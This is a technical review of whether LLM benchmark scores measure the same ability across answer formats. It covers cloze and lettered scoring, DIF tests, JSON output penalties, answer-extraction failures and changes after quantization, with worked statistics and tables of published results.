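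$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_j A_j D_j / T_j}{\sum_j B_j C_j / T_j} = \frac{45 \cdot 20/120 + 24 \cdot 30/120}{45 \cdot 10/120 + 6 \cdot 60/120} = \frac{13.5}{6.75} = 2$$

Among models of similar ability, lettered scoring doubles the odds of a right answer. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs several large American exams, multiplies the natural logarithm of such odds ratios by −2.35, which gives −1.63 here. Paek and Holland (2025) discuss the ETS rules for classifying differential item functioning (DIF) as negligible, medium or large. To count as large, an effect must be at least 1.5 in either direction and pass a significance test. This effect is big enough but would not pass the test, because even with 240 models the test statistic is 3.76, just below the 3.84 needed to rule out an effect of zero at the usual 5% level.

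The Mantel-Haenszel procedure can miss non-uniform differential item functioning, where the effect of format changes with ability, when opposite effects in different ability bands cancel out. Logistic regression can test for this change directly. Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* covers both methods.

### The same model in two formats

Mantel-Haenszel compares separate groups, such as boys and girls. A language model can answer the same question in both formats, and if each run starts afresh, the first attempt doesn't affect the second. Each model can then be compared with itself, so ability bands are unnecessary. Wu, Li and Zumbo point out that invariance is also required when the same respondents take a test repeatedly.

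Suppose the log-odds that a model answers a question correctly are *u* under cloze scoring and *u* + *δ* under lettered scoring, and the two attempts are otherwise independent. With *p*_C and *p*_L as the corresponding probabilities, compare the chance of being right only by letter with the chance of being right only by cloze:

$$\frac{p_L\,(1-p_C)}{p_C\,(1-p_L)} = e^{\delta}$$

The term *u* cancels out, and with it the model's ability, the question's difficulty and any special familiarity the model has with the topic. Only the cases where the formats disagree provide information about *δ*. McNemar's test also relies on these cases, checking whether the disagreements split evenly. The cancellation is exact only if there is no guessing, because a guessing rate does not simply add to the log-odds.

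Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in both formats. It gets 500 right both ways, 150 right only by letter, 110 right only by cloze, and 240 wrong both ways, so it scores 65% by letter and 61% by cloze. An analyst who treated the scores as coming from two unrelated models would calculate a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference and conclude that the four-point gap could be chance. The correct standard error for paired data is 1.6 points, which makes the gap statistically significant. The paired data also show that the formats disagreed on 260 questions, although the totals differ by only 40.

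Abbas and colleagues used paired tests to estimate the effect of compression on eight small models, once with cloze scoring and once with lettered scoring. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.10. Random noise would have limited it to about 0.77 even if both scoring conventions measured the same effect. Averaging the lettered scores over rotated option orders did not remove the disagreement. At least one convention therefore fails to measure a model in the same way before and after compression, but it is unclear which, because there is no error-free score to check against.

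### How to test two scoring conventions

A paired test on one model shows whether its score shifts. To find out whether two conventions measure the same ability, researchers need many models and many questions. A full study might proceed as follows:

1. Choose models that differ widely in ability and come from many separate lineages.
2. Run every model on every question under both conventions, changing nothing else.
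3. Check that the same ability, or set of abilities, explains the answers within each convention.
4. Fit a joint model that first lets the loadings, intercepts and error variances differ between conventions, then require each of them in turn to be equal. A sharp drop in fit shows which level of invariance fails.
5. Test each question for DIF, with a correction for the number of tests, and see whether the main results survive without the flagged questions.

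*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides a possible template for the joint model. The researchers studied seven AI models that grade text and images, and varied the grading prompt by adding typing errors, line breaks or synonyms. In their statistical model, each version of the prompt has its own discrimination and thresholds between grades, but all versions share one estimate of each text's or image's quality. In a study of formats, scoring conventions would replace the prompt versions, and the tested model's ability would replace the quality of the text or image. Choi and colleagues consider a restructured prompt to be a new instrument that needs its own check, and by that standard cloze and lettered scoring are also separate instruments.

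Studies that give different models different formats also need anchor questions, which behave the same way in both formats and so put the scores on a common scale. Without them, an analyst can't tell whether one format is easier or the models that took it are more able. Anchors can themselves have DIF, so *An Illustration of a Mantel-Haenszel Procedure to Flag Misbehaving Common Items* (Michaelides, 2008) proposes screening them for it. When every model takes both formats, anchors aren't needed, because each model's ability stays the same and can link the two scales. This works only if both formats draw on the same ability, so step 3 has to come first.

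The number of models is the hardest requirement to meet. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on a single question, a paired study needs about 70 models that get the question right in only one format. At best, about half of the models would do so, so the study would have to start with at least 140. A study with unpaired groups would need roughly twice as many in total, and testing hundreds of questions at once would raise both numbers further.

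Model fit also needs checking, because a wrong assumption at one step can cause errors in the next. In simulations, French and Finch found that wrongly treating unequal loadings as equal produced false alarms in later tests. Stewart and colleagues checked fit by hiding a fifth of the answers and measuring how well each model predicted them. Their results also show that estimates can be unreliable with only 81 language models. Among the single-ability versions, the one-parameter model predicted the hidden answers better than the more flexible two-parameter model, with an error of 0.330 against 0.470.

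### What researchers have tested so far

None of the studies described here applies the full sequence to cloze and lettered scoring. Abbas and colleagues come closest, but they compare scores directly instead of estimating a latent ability. Other researchers have used parts of the method to compare developers, model families and languages.

Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic on HarmBench. When they matched the models on a single overall score, 13 of 398 questions showed differential item functioning (DIF). When they instead matched on three narrower scores, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, only one question still did. This suggests that most of the DIF came from combining different behaviors into one score, but they note that the narrower scores could also have hidden real differences between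 the developers.

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, ran Mantel-Haenszel tests between families of open models. In their main analysis, they kept the set of models fixed and compared science and mathematics questions with the rest, to see whether the same features of a question's text make it difficult in both groups. They describe this as the item-side analogue of measurement invariance, not invariance itself.

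Dhar and colleagues tested about 100 models on translated questions. They used the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors, then looked for other questions that became unusually hard or easy in translation. They concluded that the differences between languages came from particular questions, not from a shift across a whole language. The same method would work for formats, but picking anchors because they look stable in the same data is somewhat circular.

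*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) paired Chinese and English versions of psychological questionnaires and used McNemar-type tests to see whether language affected how often a model gave a usable answer.

Much of the other work concerns personality scales. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three models taking a standard personality test tended to agree with opposite statements and did not show the five-factor structure found in people. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared statements that express a trait with statements that deny it. Average responses to the two kinds correlated at −0.82 among people, as they should, but at +0.68 among models, so the models' scores mostly reflected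 a habit of agreeing or disagreeing.

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality tests to 13 small models told to play a particular character. In most models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols (such as from 1–5 to A–E) shifted the answers more than rewording the statement or the character description.

These results are strong evidence that a questionnaire designed for people can measure something different in a model. They are weaker evidence about knowledge tests, which have right answers and no direct equivalent of a habit of agreeing. The closest is probably a preference for certain answer letters.

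### Whether the methods suit language models

Sühr and colleagues raise the most basic objection to applying human psychometrics to language models. Test designers calibrate a test on a defined population, such as English-speaking adults, and a language model doesn't belong to that population. The ability it measures may also not exist in the same form in a model. They compare this to strapping a heart monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the arm has no pulse. They propose building tests specifically for AI and validating them on AI systems, using many of the same statistical tools. Their objection therefore counts against comparing models with an expert baseline on a test that nobody has validated for both, but not against testing whether two formats measure the same ability in models.

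Another problem is that the available models are not a random sample of any population. Meredith (1964) partly addresses this in *Notes on factorial invariance*, showing that if the factor model holds in a parent population, the same loadings can describe any subgroup that was not selected directly on the test scores. Models could therefore be chosen by size or release date, but not for having the highest scores on the benchmark itself. Public leaderboards may encourage something close to selection on scores, because developers have more reason to submit models that do well. The critics also doubt the theorem's assumption that the factor model holds in the parent population.

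Many models are also close relatives. Paquin and Jain started with 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but these came to 869 distinct models and only 50 combinations of family and size. If *n* models come in families of *m*, and answers within a family correlate at *r*, they carry about as much information as this many independent models:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

If 100 models come in families of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each family, the effective sample size is about 24 models. Researchers can allow for this by removing near-copies and by resampling whole families when they estimate uncertainty. They can also infer family trees from models' outputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes one method, PhyloLM, which treats a prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the reply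 as a variant of that gene.

Paquin and Jain consider the duplicates harmless for estimating how hard each question is. When they split the models at random into two groups of 500, the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at 0.992. But a random split puts related models in both groups, so the correlation is weak evidence that the estimates would hold for a new family of models.

Critics also doubt that a single ability explains the scores, and the evidence is mixed:

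- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.
- *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) also found one dominant factor, in 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test.
- *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that leaderboard scores were strongly related to a single factor, but that a one-factor model generally fitted them poorly.
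- On HarmBench, three abilities predicted hidden answers better than any one-ability model did, with an error of 0.258 against 0.322.

The difference between two abilities can matter for a decision even when they are closely related. In Paquin and Jain's analysis of MMLU, ability in science and mathematics correlated at 0.965 with ability in other subjects, but choosing the top 50 models by overall score would miss about 22% of the best models in science and mathematics.

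A dominant factor across benchmarks also doesn't settle the question about formats, because if most of the benchmarks in an analysis used lettered answers, skill at handling letters would become part of that factor. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) recommends an older psychometric design that avoids this by measuring each of several abilities with several methods. If scores for different abilities agree more when they are measured with the same method, the method is contributing to the scores.

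An item response model estimates the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly, but this probability has no obvious meaning for an AI model that always gives the same answer. For people, it can mean the share of equally able test-takers who would answer correctly. It can mean the same for a pool of AI models, but it then describes the pool and may change when new models are added. Evaluators can instead sample several answers from each AI model or vary the prompt to get a probability for each one.

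### Whether the requirement is too strict

Researchers who compare human cultures disagree about how much invariance to require. According to *GYROval* (2026), some consider strict invariance far too restrictive for comparative research, while others reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. French and Finch acknowledge that full invariance may be rare in practice. Often only some parts of a test work differently between groups, which is called partial invariance, and researchers must judge whether the differences are large enough to matter. A few questions with DIF in opposite directions may barely change a total score, but a small shift in the same direction on every question can add up to many points.

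Many sets of models are also too small for formal testing. The Humanity's Last Exam study concluded that its 29 models were too few to test invariance across model families. Stewart and colleagues chose simpler DIF tests partly because they had only 11 Anthropic models. Requiring a formal test before every comparison would therefore rule out most comparisons between AI models, including many that are probably sound.

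*Measured or Real?* (2026) proposes the more practical rule of comparing models only within the same prompt setting and using one set of settings for all of them. This rule doesn't require a latent ability or hundreds of models. It prevents researchers from comparing one model's lettered score with another's cloze score, although a shared format can still favor one model. When the data can't support a comparison, the paper advises researchers to report that as their result.

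## Do format effects fade as models become more capable?

Many of the largest format effects were measured on models that were small, old or not yet tuned to follow instructions. If the strongest models score the same in any format, safety testers can worry less about scoring, and a single published standard may be enough. But if the formats measure different abilities, some gaps should remain no matter how good the models get.

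Rewording the prompt or reordering the options now makes little difference to strong reasoning models' scores. But the gap between cloze and lettered scores has grown, and some strong models still lose marks when they must answer in a particular form.

### Cloze and lettered scores

Biderman and colleagues scored five open models on ARC-Challenge in both formats, without solved examples.

| | Cloze | Lettered | Difference |
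|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | −11.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | −14.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | −0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | +22.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | +24.6 |

The weaker models do better with cloze scoring, and the stronger ones do much better with lettered scoring. The later and mostly larger models that Borchmann tested gained 27 to 32 points from lettered scoring on the same benchmark. The gap between the two formats has reversed and then widened.

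Qian and colleagues, at the University of Oslo, studied which scoring setup is most informative about a model that is still in training. Developers may compare collections of training text by training a small model on each and keeping the collection whose model scores best, so a misleading score can lead them to choose the wrong one.

They tested 26 models of 2 billion parameters on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. Each model was trained on one language, and models of the same language differed only in their training text. Qian and colleagues scored 11 checkpoints of each model, which are copies saved during training, and varied eight parts of the setup. Nobody knows the right setup in advance, so they looked for three properties:

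- Monotonicity means that scores rise as training continues. They measured it by the rank correlation between the amount of training and the score.
- Non-randomness means that the best model is clearly above chance. They took its final score minus the chance score, and divided by the typical variation over a model's last five checkpoints.
- Ranking consistency means that the order of the models doesn't keep changing. They averaged Kendall's τ between the rankings at successive checkpoints.

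Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair. If the rankings agree on the order of *C* pairs and disagree on *D* pairs, then:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. Two of the setups produced rankings of the six Norwegian models with a τ of −0.6, which means they disagreed on the order of 12 of the 15 pairs of models. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, came first under one setup and last under the other.

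| | First setup | Second setup |
|---|---|---|
| Format | cloze | lettered |
| Normalization | none | per character |
| Mark for each question | right or wrong | probability of the correct answer |
| Scale for each task | chance counts as 0 | standard deviations from the task's mean |
| Final average | over categories of task | over tasks |

Five things changed at once, so the reversal doesn't show the effect of format alone. Part of the reversal may also be noise, because lettered scores carry little information about models this small.

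Qian and colleagues then repeated the analysis on checkpoints of three larger models, OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B. They compared pairs of setups that differed only in format and, for each property, calculated each format's win rate, the percentage of pairs in which it did better.

| | 2B models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze, all three properties | 76 | 61 |
| Lettered, all three properties | 20 | 38 |
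| Lettered, monotonicity only | 2 | 30 |
| Lettered, ranking consistency only | 33 | 71 |

(The overall rates don't add up to 100% because a hybrid format, which lists the options but scores the answer texts, also took part in Norwegian.)

These rates suggest that lettered scoring becomes a better guide to training progress as models grow. They count narrow and wide wins equally, so they don't show how far apart the cloze and lettered scores are or whether that gap is shrinking. The comparison of formats covers only Finnish and Norwegian. The larger models also trained on at least 60 times as much text, so the change may come from training as well as size. With only three models to rank, τ can take just four values, and Qian and colleagues call the differences "suggestive rather than conclusive". Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters are also far from the frontier.

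Accuracy with the best of several prompts exceeded the average across prompts by 3.0 points at the first checkpoint and by 5.3 at the last. Part of this gap arises because picking the highest score biases the result upward, but there is no sign here that prompts matter less as a small model learns.

### Wording, labels and option order

Researchers first documented sensitivity to prompt format in models that are now several generations old. Sclar and colleagues found that open models could be very sensitive to formatting changes that left the meaning intact, and argued that a score from one format can misrepresent a model. Mizrahi and colleagues called in 2024 for testing with several prompts. In *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues tested changes as small as removing the subject's name from the instructions, and compared lettered, hybrid and cloze scoring.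 In 2023, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that running BBQ, a standard test of social bias, took "many tricky judgment calls" (quoted by Biderman and colleagues).

*Mind the Gap* (2025) examines an even smaller choice, how to handle the space before the answer letter. A lettered prompt usually ends with "Answer:", and the program compares the probabilities of the letters that could come next. In many vocabularies, "D" and "D" with a space in front are different tokens. Some published studies put the space in the prompt and compare the bare letters, while others leave it out and compare the letters with the space attached.

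Attaching the space to the letter raised the MMLU scores of all 15 open models in the study by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and moved Qwen 2.5 72B into first place ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. In the Llama 3.1 base models, the gain fell from 2.5 points at 8 billion parameters to 0.5 at 70 billion, but between the small and large Qwen 2.5 models it fell only from 1.6 to 1.3. The large Qwen model gained more than 11 points on HellaSwag, so size alone doesn't remove the effect.

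Step-by-step reasoning may reduce format effects more than greater capability does. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering, its MMLU gain fell from 2.5 points to a statistically insignificant 0.5. Without that reasoning, numbering or shuffling the options changed the same model's score by less than a point, but listing the options before the question lowered it by about 17 points.

Some of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They attribute much of the variation to log-probability scoring and to rigid matching rules that reject correct answers worded differently. If they are right, better scoring would reduce prompt effects without any change in the models.

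The best evidence that format effects fade is Ku (2026), *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The prompts ranged from the question alone to a detailed method with an expert persona. In a separate test, Ku shuffled the five answer options. The table shows results for five of the models.

| | Bare question | Persona and method | "Only the letter" | Options shuffled |
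|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 | 57.5 |

The two small models' scores changed by less than two points, although they had plenty of room to rise or fall. This fits the idea that reasoning before answering makes a model less sensitive to layout, whatever its overall ability. Their answers to individual questions were much less stable. Shuffling the options changed whether the 7B model was right on 308 questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Much of this instability is ordinary randomness, since the model gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of questions.

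Ku's results also show how easily a short test can suggest a format effect. On a separate 77-question exam, the 8B model scored 53% with the bare question and 70% with the letter-only instruction, but this difference disappeared on the larger set.

Reasoning models can still be affected by option order. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, found that their copy of TruthfulQA listed the correct answer first in every question. Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored at least 99.6% on it. After they shuffled the options, the model scored below 23.8%, the score for always choosing A.

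### Why high scores hide format effects

A model that already scores close to 100% has little room to improve, and even a large relative increase in its errors costs few points. Suppose a change of format multiplies the odds of a right answer by *R*. A score of *p* then becomes:

$$p' = \frac{R\,p}{1 - p + R\,p}$$

The table shows the effect of doubling the odds, assuming for simplicity that all questions are equally hard.

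| Score before | Score after | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| 80.0 | 88.9 | 8.9 |
| 95.0 | 97.4 | 2.4 |
| 98.8 | 99.4 | 0.6 |

The same underlying effect looks nearly 30 times smaller for a model that scores as high as GPT-5 than for one that scores 50%. Ku tested whether scores were equivalent to within 2 points, but GPT-5 could have made twice as many errors and still passed. When Ku shuffled the options, only five of GPT-5's 1,037 answers changed between right and wrong, which is better evidence of stability.

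Stability across formats is least useful for safety testing when a model scores near the maximum. A test is most informative about whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability while the model still gets a fair share of the questions wrong.

### Structured answers

Software often requires a model to reply in JSON, a format with named fields that a program can read. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured how JSON and three similar formats affected scores on math, science and logic questions. Six open models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points on average. Larger models lost somewhat less than smaller models from the same family. For example, Qwen3 32B lost 5.8 points and Qwen3 8B lost 6.6.

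Among closed models, GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points, but the newer GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 1.2 to 2.5 points. In these tests, the prompt asked for the format. When software instead blocked every token that would break the format, GPT-5.4-nano's math score fell by 59 points in XML, another structured format.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that the penalty depends on how close a task is to a model's limit. JSON changed the scores of four models by at most 4 points on grade-school math, but the results on competition problems were very different.

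| | Free text | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 44.0 |

Haiku's score fell mostly because its replies ran out of tokens. Almost half of its JSON replies hit the 2,048-token limit, and its score recovered to 84.0% when Fan raised the limit to 8,192. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one. Fan suggests that GPT-4o-mini's reasoning and formatting compete for the same capacity. Letting the model reason freely before it filled in the JSON recovered 87% of the loss, which supports this explanation.

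Haiku's result seems to conflict with the small gain that Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found for the same model. The length of the form probably explains much of the difference, since Haiku also lost nothing in Fan's experiments when the JSON had only one field for reasoning.

Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on competition math (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and the math questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

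| | Questions | Loss under JSON (points) | Right only in free text | Right only in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 133 | 5.3 | 10 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4.0 | 17 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 500 | 0.2 | 41 | 40 |

Neither of the first two losses is statistically significant on its own. Together they are (*p* = 0.024), but Fan calls the combined analysis exploratory, and the result is no longer significant when the third test is added. Fan attributes the third result to the questions being too hard for format to matter. That explanation isn't fully convincing, because Opus got 28.8% of them right and 81 answers changed between right and wrong.

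Sonnet's apparent resistance to format effects is also uncertain. It scored 93% with the detailed JSON in one set of runs but 60% and 63% in later repeats, while its scores in the other formats stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to changes in how the company served the model, which outsiders can't check. The evidence is therefore too weak to show whether format has a small effect on frontier models or none.

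### Answers the program can't find

The scoring program has to find the final answer in a model's reply, and if it finds none, it usually marks the question wrong. Suppose a model would get a share *A* of the questions right, but the program can't find an answer in a share *f* of the replies. If these failures are equally likely on all questions, the measured score is *A*(1 − *f*).

Phi-4-Reasoning scored 30.3% on ARC-Challenge when Manik and Wang marked its replies with a strict rule, and 84.9% when they used a lenient rule that searched the whole reply for an answer. On GSM8K, the strict rule extracted no answer from 96% to 98% of replies, most of which consisted of visible reasoning.

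Clearer instructions improve scores. Manik and Wang compared a prompt that demanded only the answer with one that allowed short reasoning followed by a marked final line. Average strict accuracy for four models on ARC-Challenge rose from 57.9% to 89.3%. Both the reasoning and the more recognizable answer contributed to this gain.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a pattern-matching program failed to find an answer in replies to multiple-choice questions. These are some of the failure rates, in percent.

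| | ARC-Challenge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 97.6 | 83.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.1 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.1 | 21.2 |

Failures become less common as models get larger in the EuroLLM and Gemma families, but more common in Apertus. They are much more common on GPQA, the harder benchmark, for every model except the smallest EuroLLM. An evaluator who checked the program only on easy questions could therefore miss the problem.

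Stronger models can lose answers because their reasoning runs too long. On *ATLAS* (2025), a benchmark of very hard science questions, 10.4% of Grok-4's replies and 8.2% of Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking's were cut off, while almost no model produced invalid JSON. By the formula above, a model that would have scored 60% loses about six points if a tenth of its replies yield no answer. The real loss is probably smaller, because models tend to write the most on questions they would have got wrong anyway.

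### Open and closed models in one table

Cloze scoring is rarely possible for closed models, so evaluators usually have the model either pick a letter or write an answer without seeing options. Scores on those two formats still differed widely for the large models that Raman and colleagues tested. Cloze scoring remains common for base models, training checkpoints and other open-weight models, and it is often more informative for small models still in training.

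Problems arise when one table mixes open and closed models. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,500 graduate-level math questions, with three options each, for *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*. For open models, they compared the per-token log-probabilities of the answer texts after the question. Closed models were given the options and had to write one option's label inside a specified tag. Any other reply counted as wrong.

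The best open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, scored 89.4%, and the best closed one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 90.9%. This 1.5-point difference can't support either of Raimondi and colleagues' conclusions, that closed models are still ahead and that specialized open models are rapidly catching up. The difference could be chance, since its standard error is about 1.1 points if the two scores are treated as independent. It is also much smaller than the shifts of 20 points or more that switching between cloze and lettered scoring has produced on other exam questions. If Qwen3-Coder gained even a few points from seeing the options, it would take the lead.

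Raimondi and colleagues had good reasons to use log-probabilities where they could, since the method gives the same result every time and avoids failures to extract an answer. But they could also have given the open models the prompt written for the closed ones. Publishing both scores for the open models would have allowed a like-for-like comparison with the closed models and an estimate of how much the format changed the scores.

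### An experiment to settle the question

No study described here compares cloze, lettered and generated-answer scoring on the same questions across models of widely varying ability, including frontier models. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) offers a starting point because it uses matched multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in and open-ended versions of each question.

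A decisive study would test several families of models, from small to frontier, on questions that make sense with or without answer options. Open models would answer in all three formats, and closed models would answer by letter and in writing. The researchers would give every model enough tokens to finish its reasoning and count missing answers separately from wrong ones. They would run each format more than once to separate the effect of format from random variation between runs.

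The analysis could then estimate how the shift changes with ability. Let *θ* be a model's ability, with zero as the average, *b* a question's difficulty, and *f* a marker equal to 0 for one format and 1 for the other. Leaving guessing aside, the log-odds of a right answer are:

$$\theta - b + f\,(\delta + \gamma\,\theta)$$

*δ* is the format shift for a model of average ability, and *γ* is how much that shift changes per unit of ability. If *δ* is positive, a negative *γ* means the effect shrinks as models improve. If *γ* is zero, the effect can fade in percentage points only because scores approach the ceiling. Fan ran a similar analysis for JSON and found a significantly smaller penalty in models that did better on other hard benchmarks, but the analysis covered only four models.

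Such a study would also need many more questions near each model's limit. If two formats give different results on a tenth of the questions, measuring the score difference between them with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,000 questions. Fan's AIME test had 133. Suitable questions are scarce for the strongest models. Fan knew of no public math benchmark on which Opus 4.7 scores between 50% and 70%, so researchers would first have to write one or assemble one from harder collections.

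## Is the shift the same for every model?

If lettered scoring added ten points to every model's cloze score, a developer who switched formats could raise the cut-off by ten points and reach the same verdicts. If the shift changed steadily with ability, a table could convert each cloze score to a lettered one. But a table won't work if models with the same cloze score get very different lettered scores, or if a change to a model raises its score in one format and lowers it in the other.

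Biderman and colleagues' results on ARC-Challenge rule out a constant shift, since lettered scoring lowered the weaker models' scores and raised the stronger models' scores. A conversion table might still work if the shift depends only on a model's ability. Studies that change one thing about a model, and score it in several ways before and after, are a more precise test of this.

### When the measurement error changes too

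Abbas and colleagues start from the formula that epidemiologists use for an imperfect medical test. Let *π* be the true rate of something, such as the share of requests that a model refuses. The instrument's sensitivity *s* is the share of real refusals that it detects, and its specificity *c* is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves out. The measured rate is then:

$$m = s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

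Write *f* for the original model and *q* for the quantized one. To split the difference between the two measured rates, add and subtract the rate that the original error would have given for the quantized model, which is *s*_f *π*_q + (1 − *c*_f)(1 − *π*_q). Collecting terms gives:

$$m_q - m_f = (\pi_q - \pi_f)(s_f + c_f - 1) + \pi_q\,(s_q - s_f) + (1-\pi_q)(c_f - c_q)$$

The first term on the right is the true change multiplied by a factor of at most 1. The factor is positive for any instrument that does better than chance, so this term can understate the true change but can't reverse it. The other two terms are zero unless the instrument's error differs between the two models. If it does, they can produce an apparent change where there is none or reverse a real one.

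The same algebra applies to a knowledge test if *π* is the share of questions whose answers the model has learned, *s* is its chance of being marked correct on those, and 1 − *c* is its chance of being marked correct on the rest. The numbers here are invented.

| | Questions known | *s* | *c* | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 67.0% |
| Compressed, same error | 65% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 70.5% |
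| Compressed, worse at matching answers to letters | 65% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 60.8% |

If the error stays the same, a five-point gain in knowledge raises the score by 3.5 points. In the last row, the model has more knowledge than the original but scores about six points lower.

If *s* and *c* are the same for all models, each level of knowledge has one expected score, which a developer can use as the cut-off. If they vary, a model that knows 60% of the answers might score 67% or 58%, depending on how well it handles the answer letters.

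People can check a refusal count by reading the replies. Abbas and colleagues sent 520 harmful requests to eight small models and first counted refusals with a program that searched for phrases such as "I can't". It missed many refusals from one model family whose replies used curly apostrophes. After they fixed this and made the program search the whole reply, it recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals when the models were compressed to 4 bits. When they calibrated the results against two human annotators, the estimated drop shrank to 3.6 points, and the estimated rise in harmful compliance was 2.6 points.

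That calibration assumes that people would find the same share of refusals before and after compression among replies the automatic tools classify alike, which is close to assuming that the error doesn't change. The annotators had labelled only 51 replies from the two versions being compared, far too few to test this assumption. From these, the estimated shift in harmful compliance within a class of replies was 4.9 points, with a 95% interval from −23 to 31.

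### Eight small models before and after compression

Human labels can't show whether a model really knew the answer to a multiple-choice question, so Abbas and colleagues compared the changes measured under different scoring conventions on the same questions. They tested eight models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, each in its original form, with 16 bits per number, and in 8-bit and 4-bit versions.

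SmolLM2-1.7B is the clearest example. On 2,000 questions from HaluEval, which asks a model to choose between a correct answer and a made-up one, 4-bit compression changed SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy as follows.

| Scoring convention | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Cloze, per token | +9.8 |
| Cloze, raw sum | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Lettered, correct answer always first | −13.6 |
| Lettered, average of both orders | −7.3 |

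The last two rows imply a change of only about −1 point when the correct answer came second, so much of the 13.6-point drop came from the model becoming less inclined to pick the first option. Averaging the two orders balances the positions, but the resulting change still has the opposite sign to the change in the per-token cloze score. A conversion table would have to map a higher cloze score to a lower lettered score for this model and do the reverse for others.

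The disagreement between cloze and lettered results extends well beyond one model. The correlation of 0.10 mentioned earlier is a rank correlation over 64 pairs of changes, from eight models, two levels of compression and four sets of questions.

To estimate the ceiling that noise puts on this correlation, Abbas and colleagues split each question set into random halves 1,000 times and correlated the changes measured on the two halves. This gave a reliability of 0.70 for cloze and 0.84 for lettered scoring. Two noisy measures of the same quantity should correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

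$$\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.84} \approx 0.77$$

The observed correlation of 0.10 is far below that ceiling, which has a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.83. By contrast, the changes produced by per-token and raw-sum cloze scores correlated at 0.60, close to their ceiling of 0.62. The choice between letters and answer texts therefore matters more here than the choice of normalization.

Individual findings can still depend on the normalization. Of the ten changes that were significant under per-token cloze scoring, only one stayed significant in the same direction under both the raw sum and PMI. Abbas and colleagues recommend cloze scoring for small models, but they would accept an effect only if it appears under several normalizations. That seems a sensible precaution, though it doesn't establish that cloze scoring is closer to the truth.

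Programs usually process questions in batches to save time, and with 8-bit compression, a model's answer sometimes depended on which other questions were in the same batch. In six models, rearranging the batches changed between 0.8% and 6.4% of choices, which was 57% to 119% of the number changed by compression itself. With 4-bit compression, the answers hardly depended on the batch.

### A preference for a position

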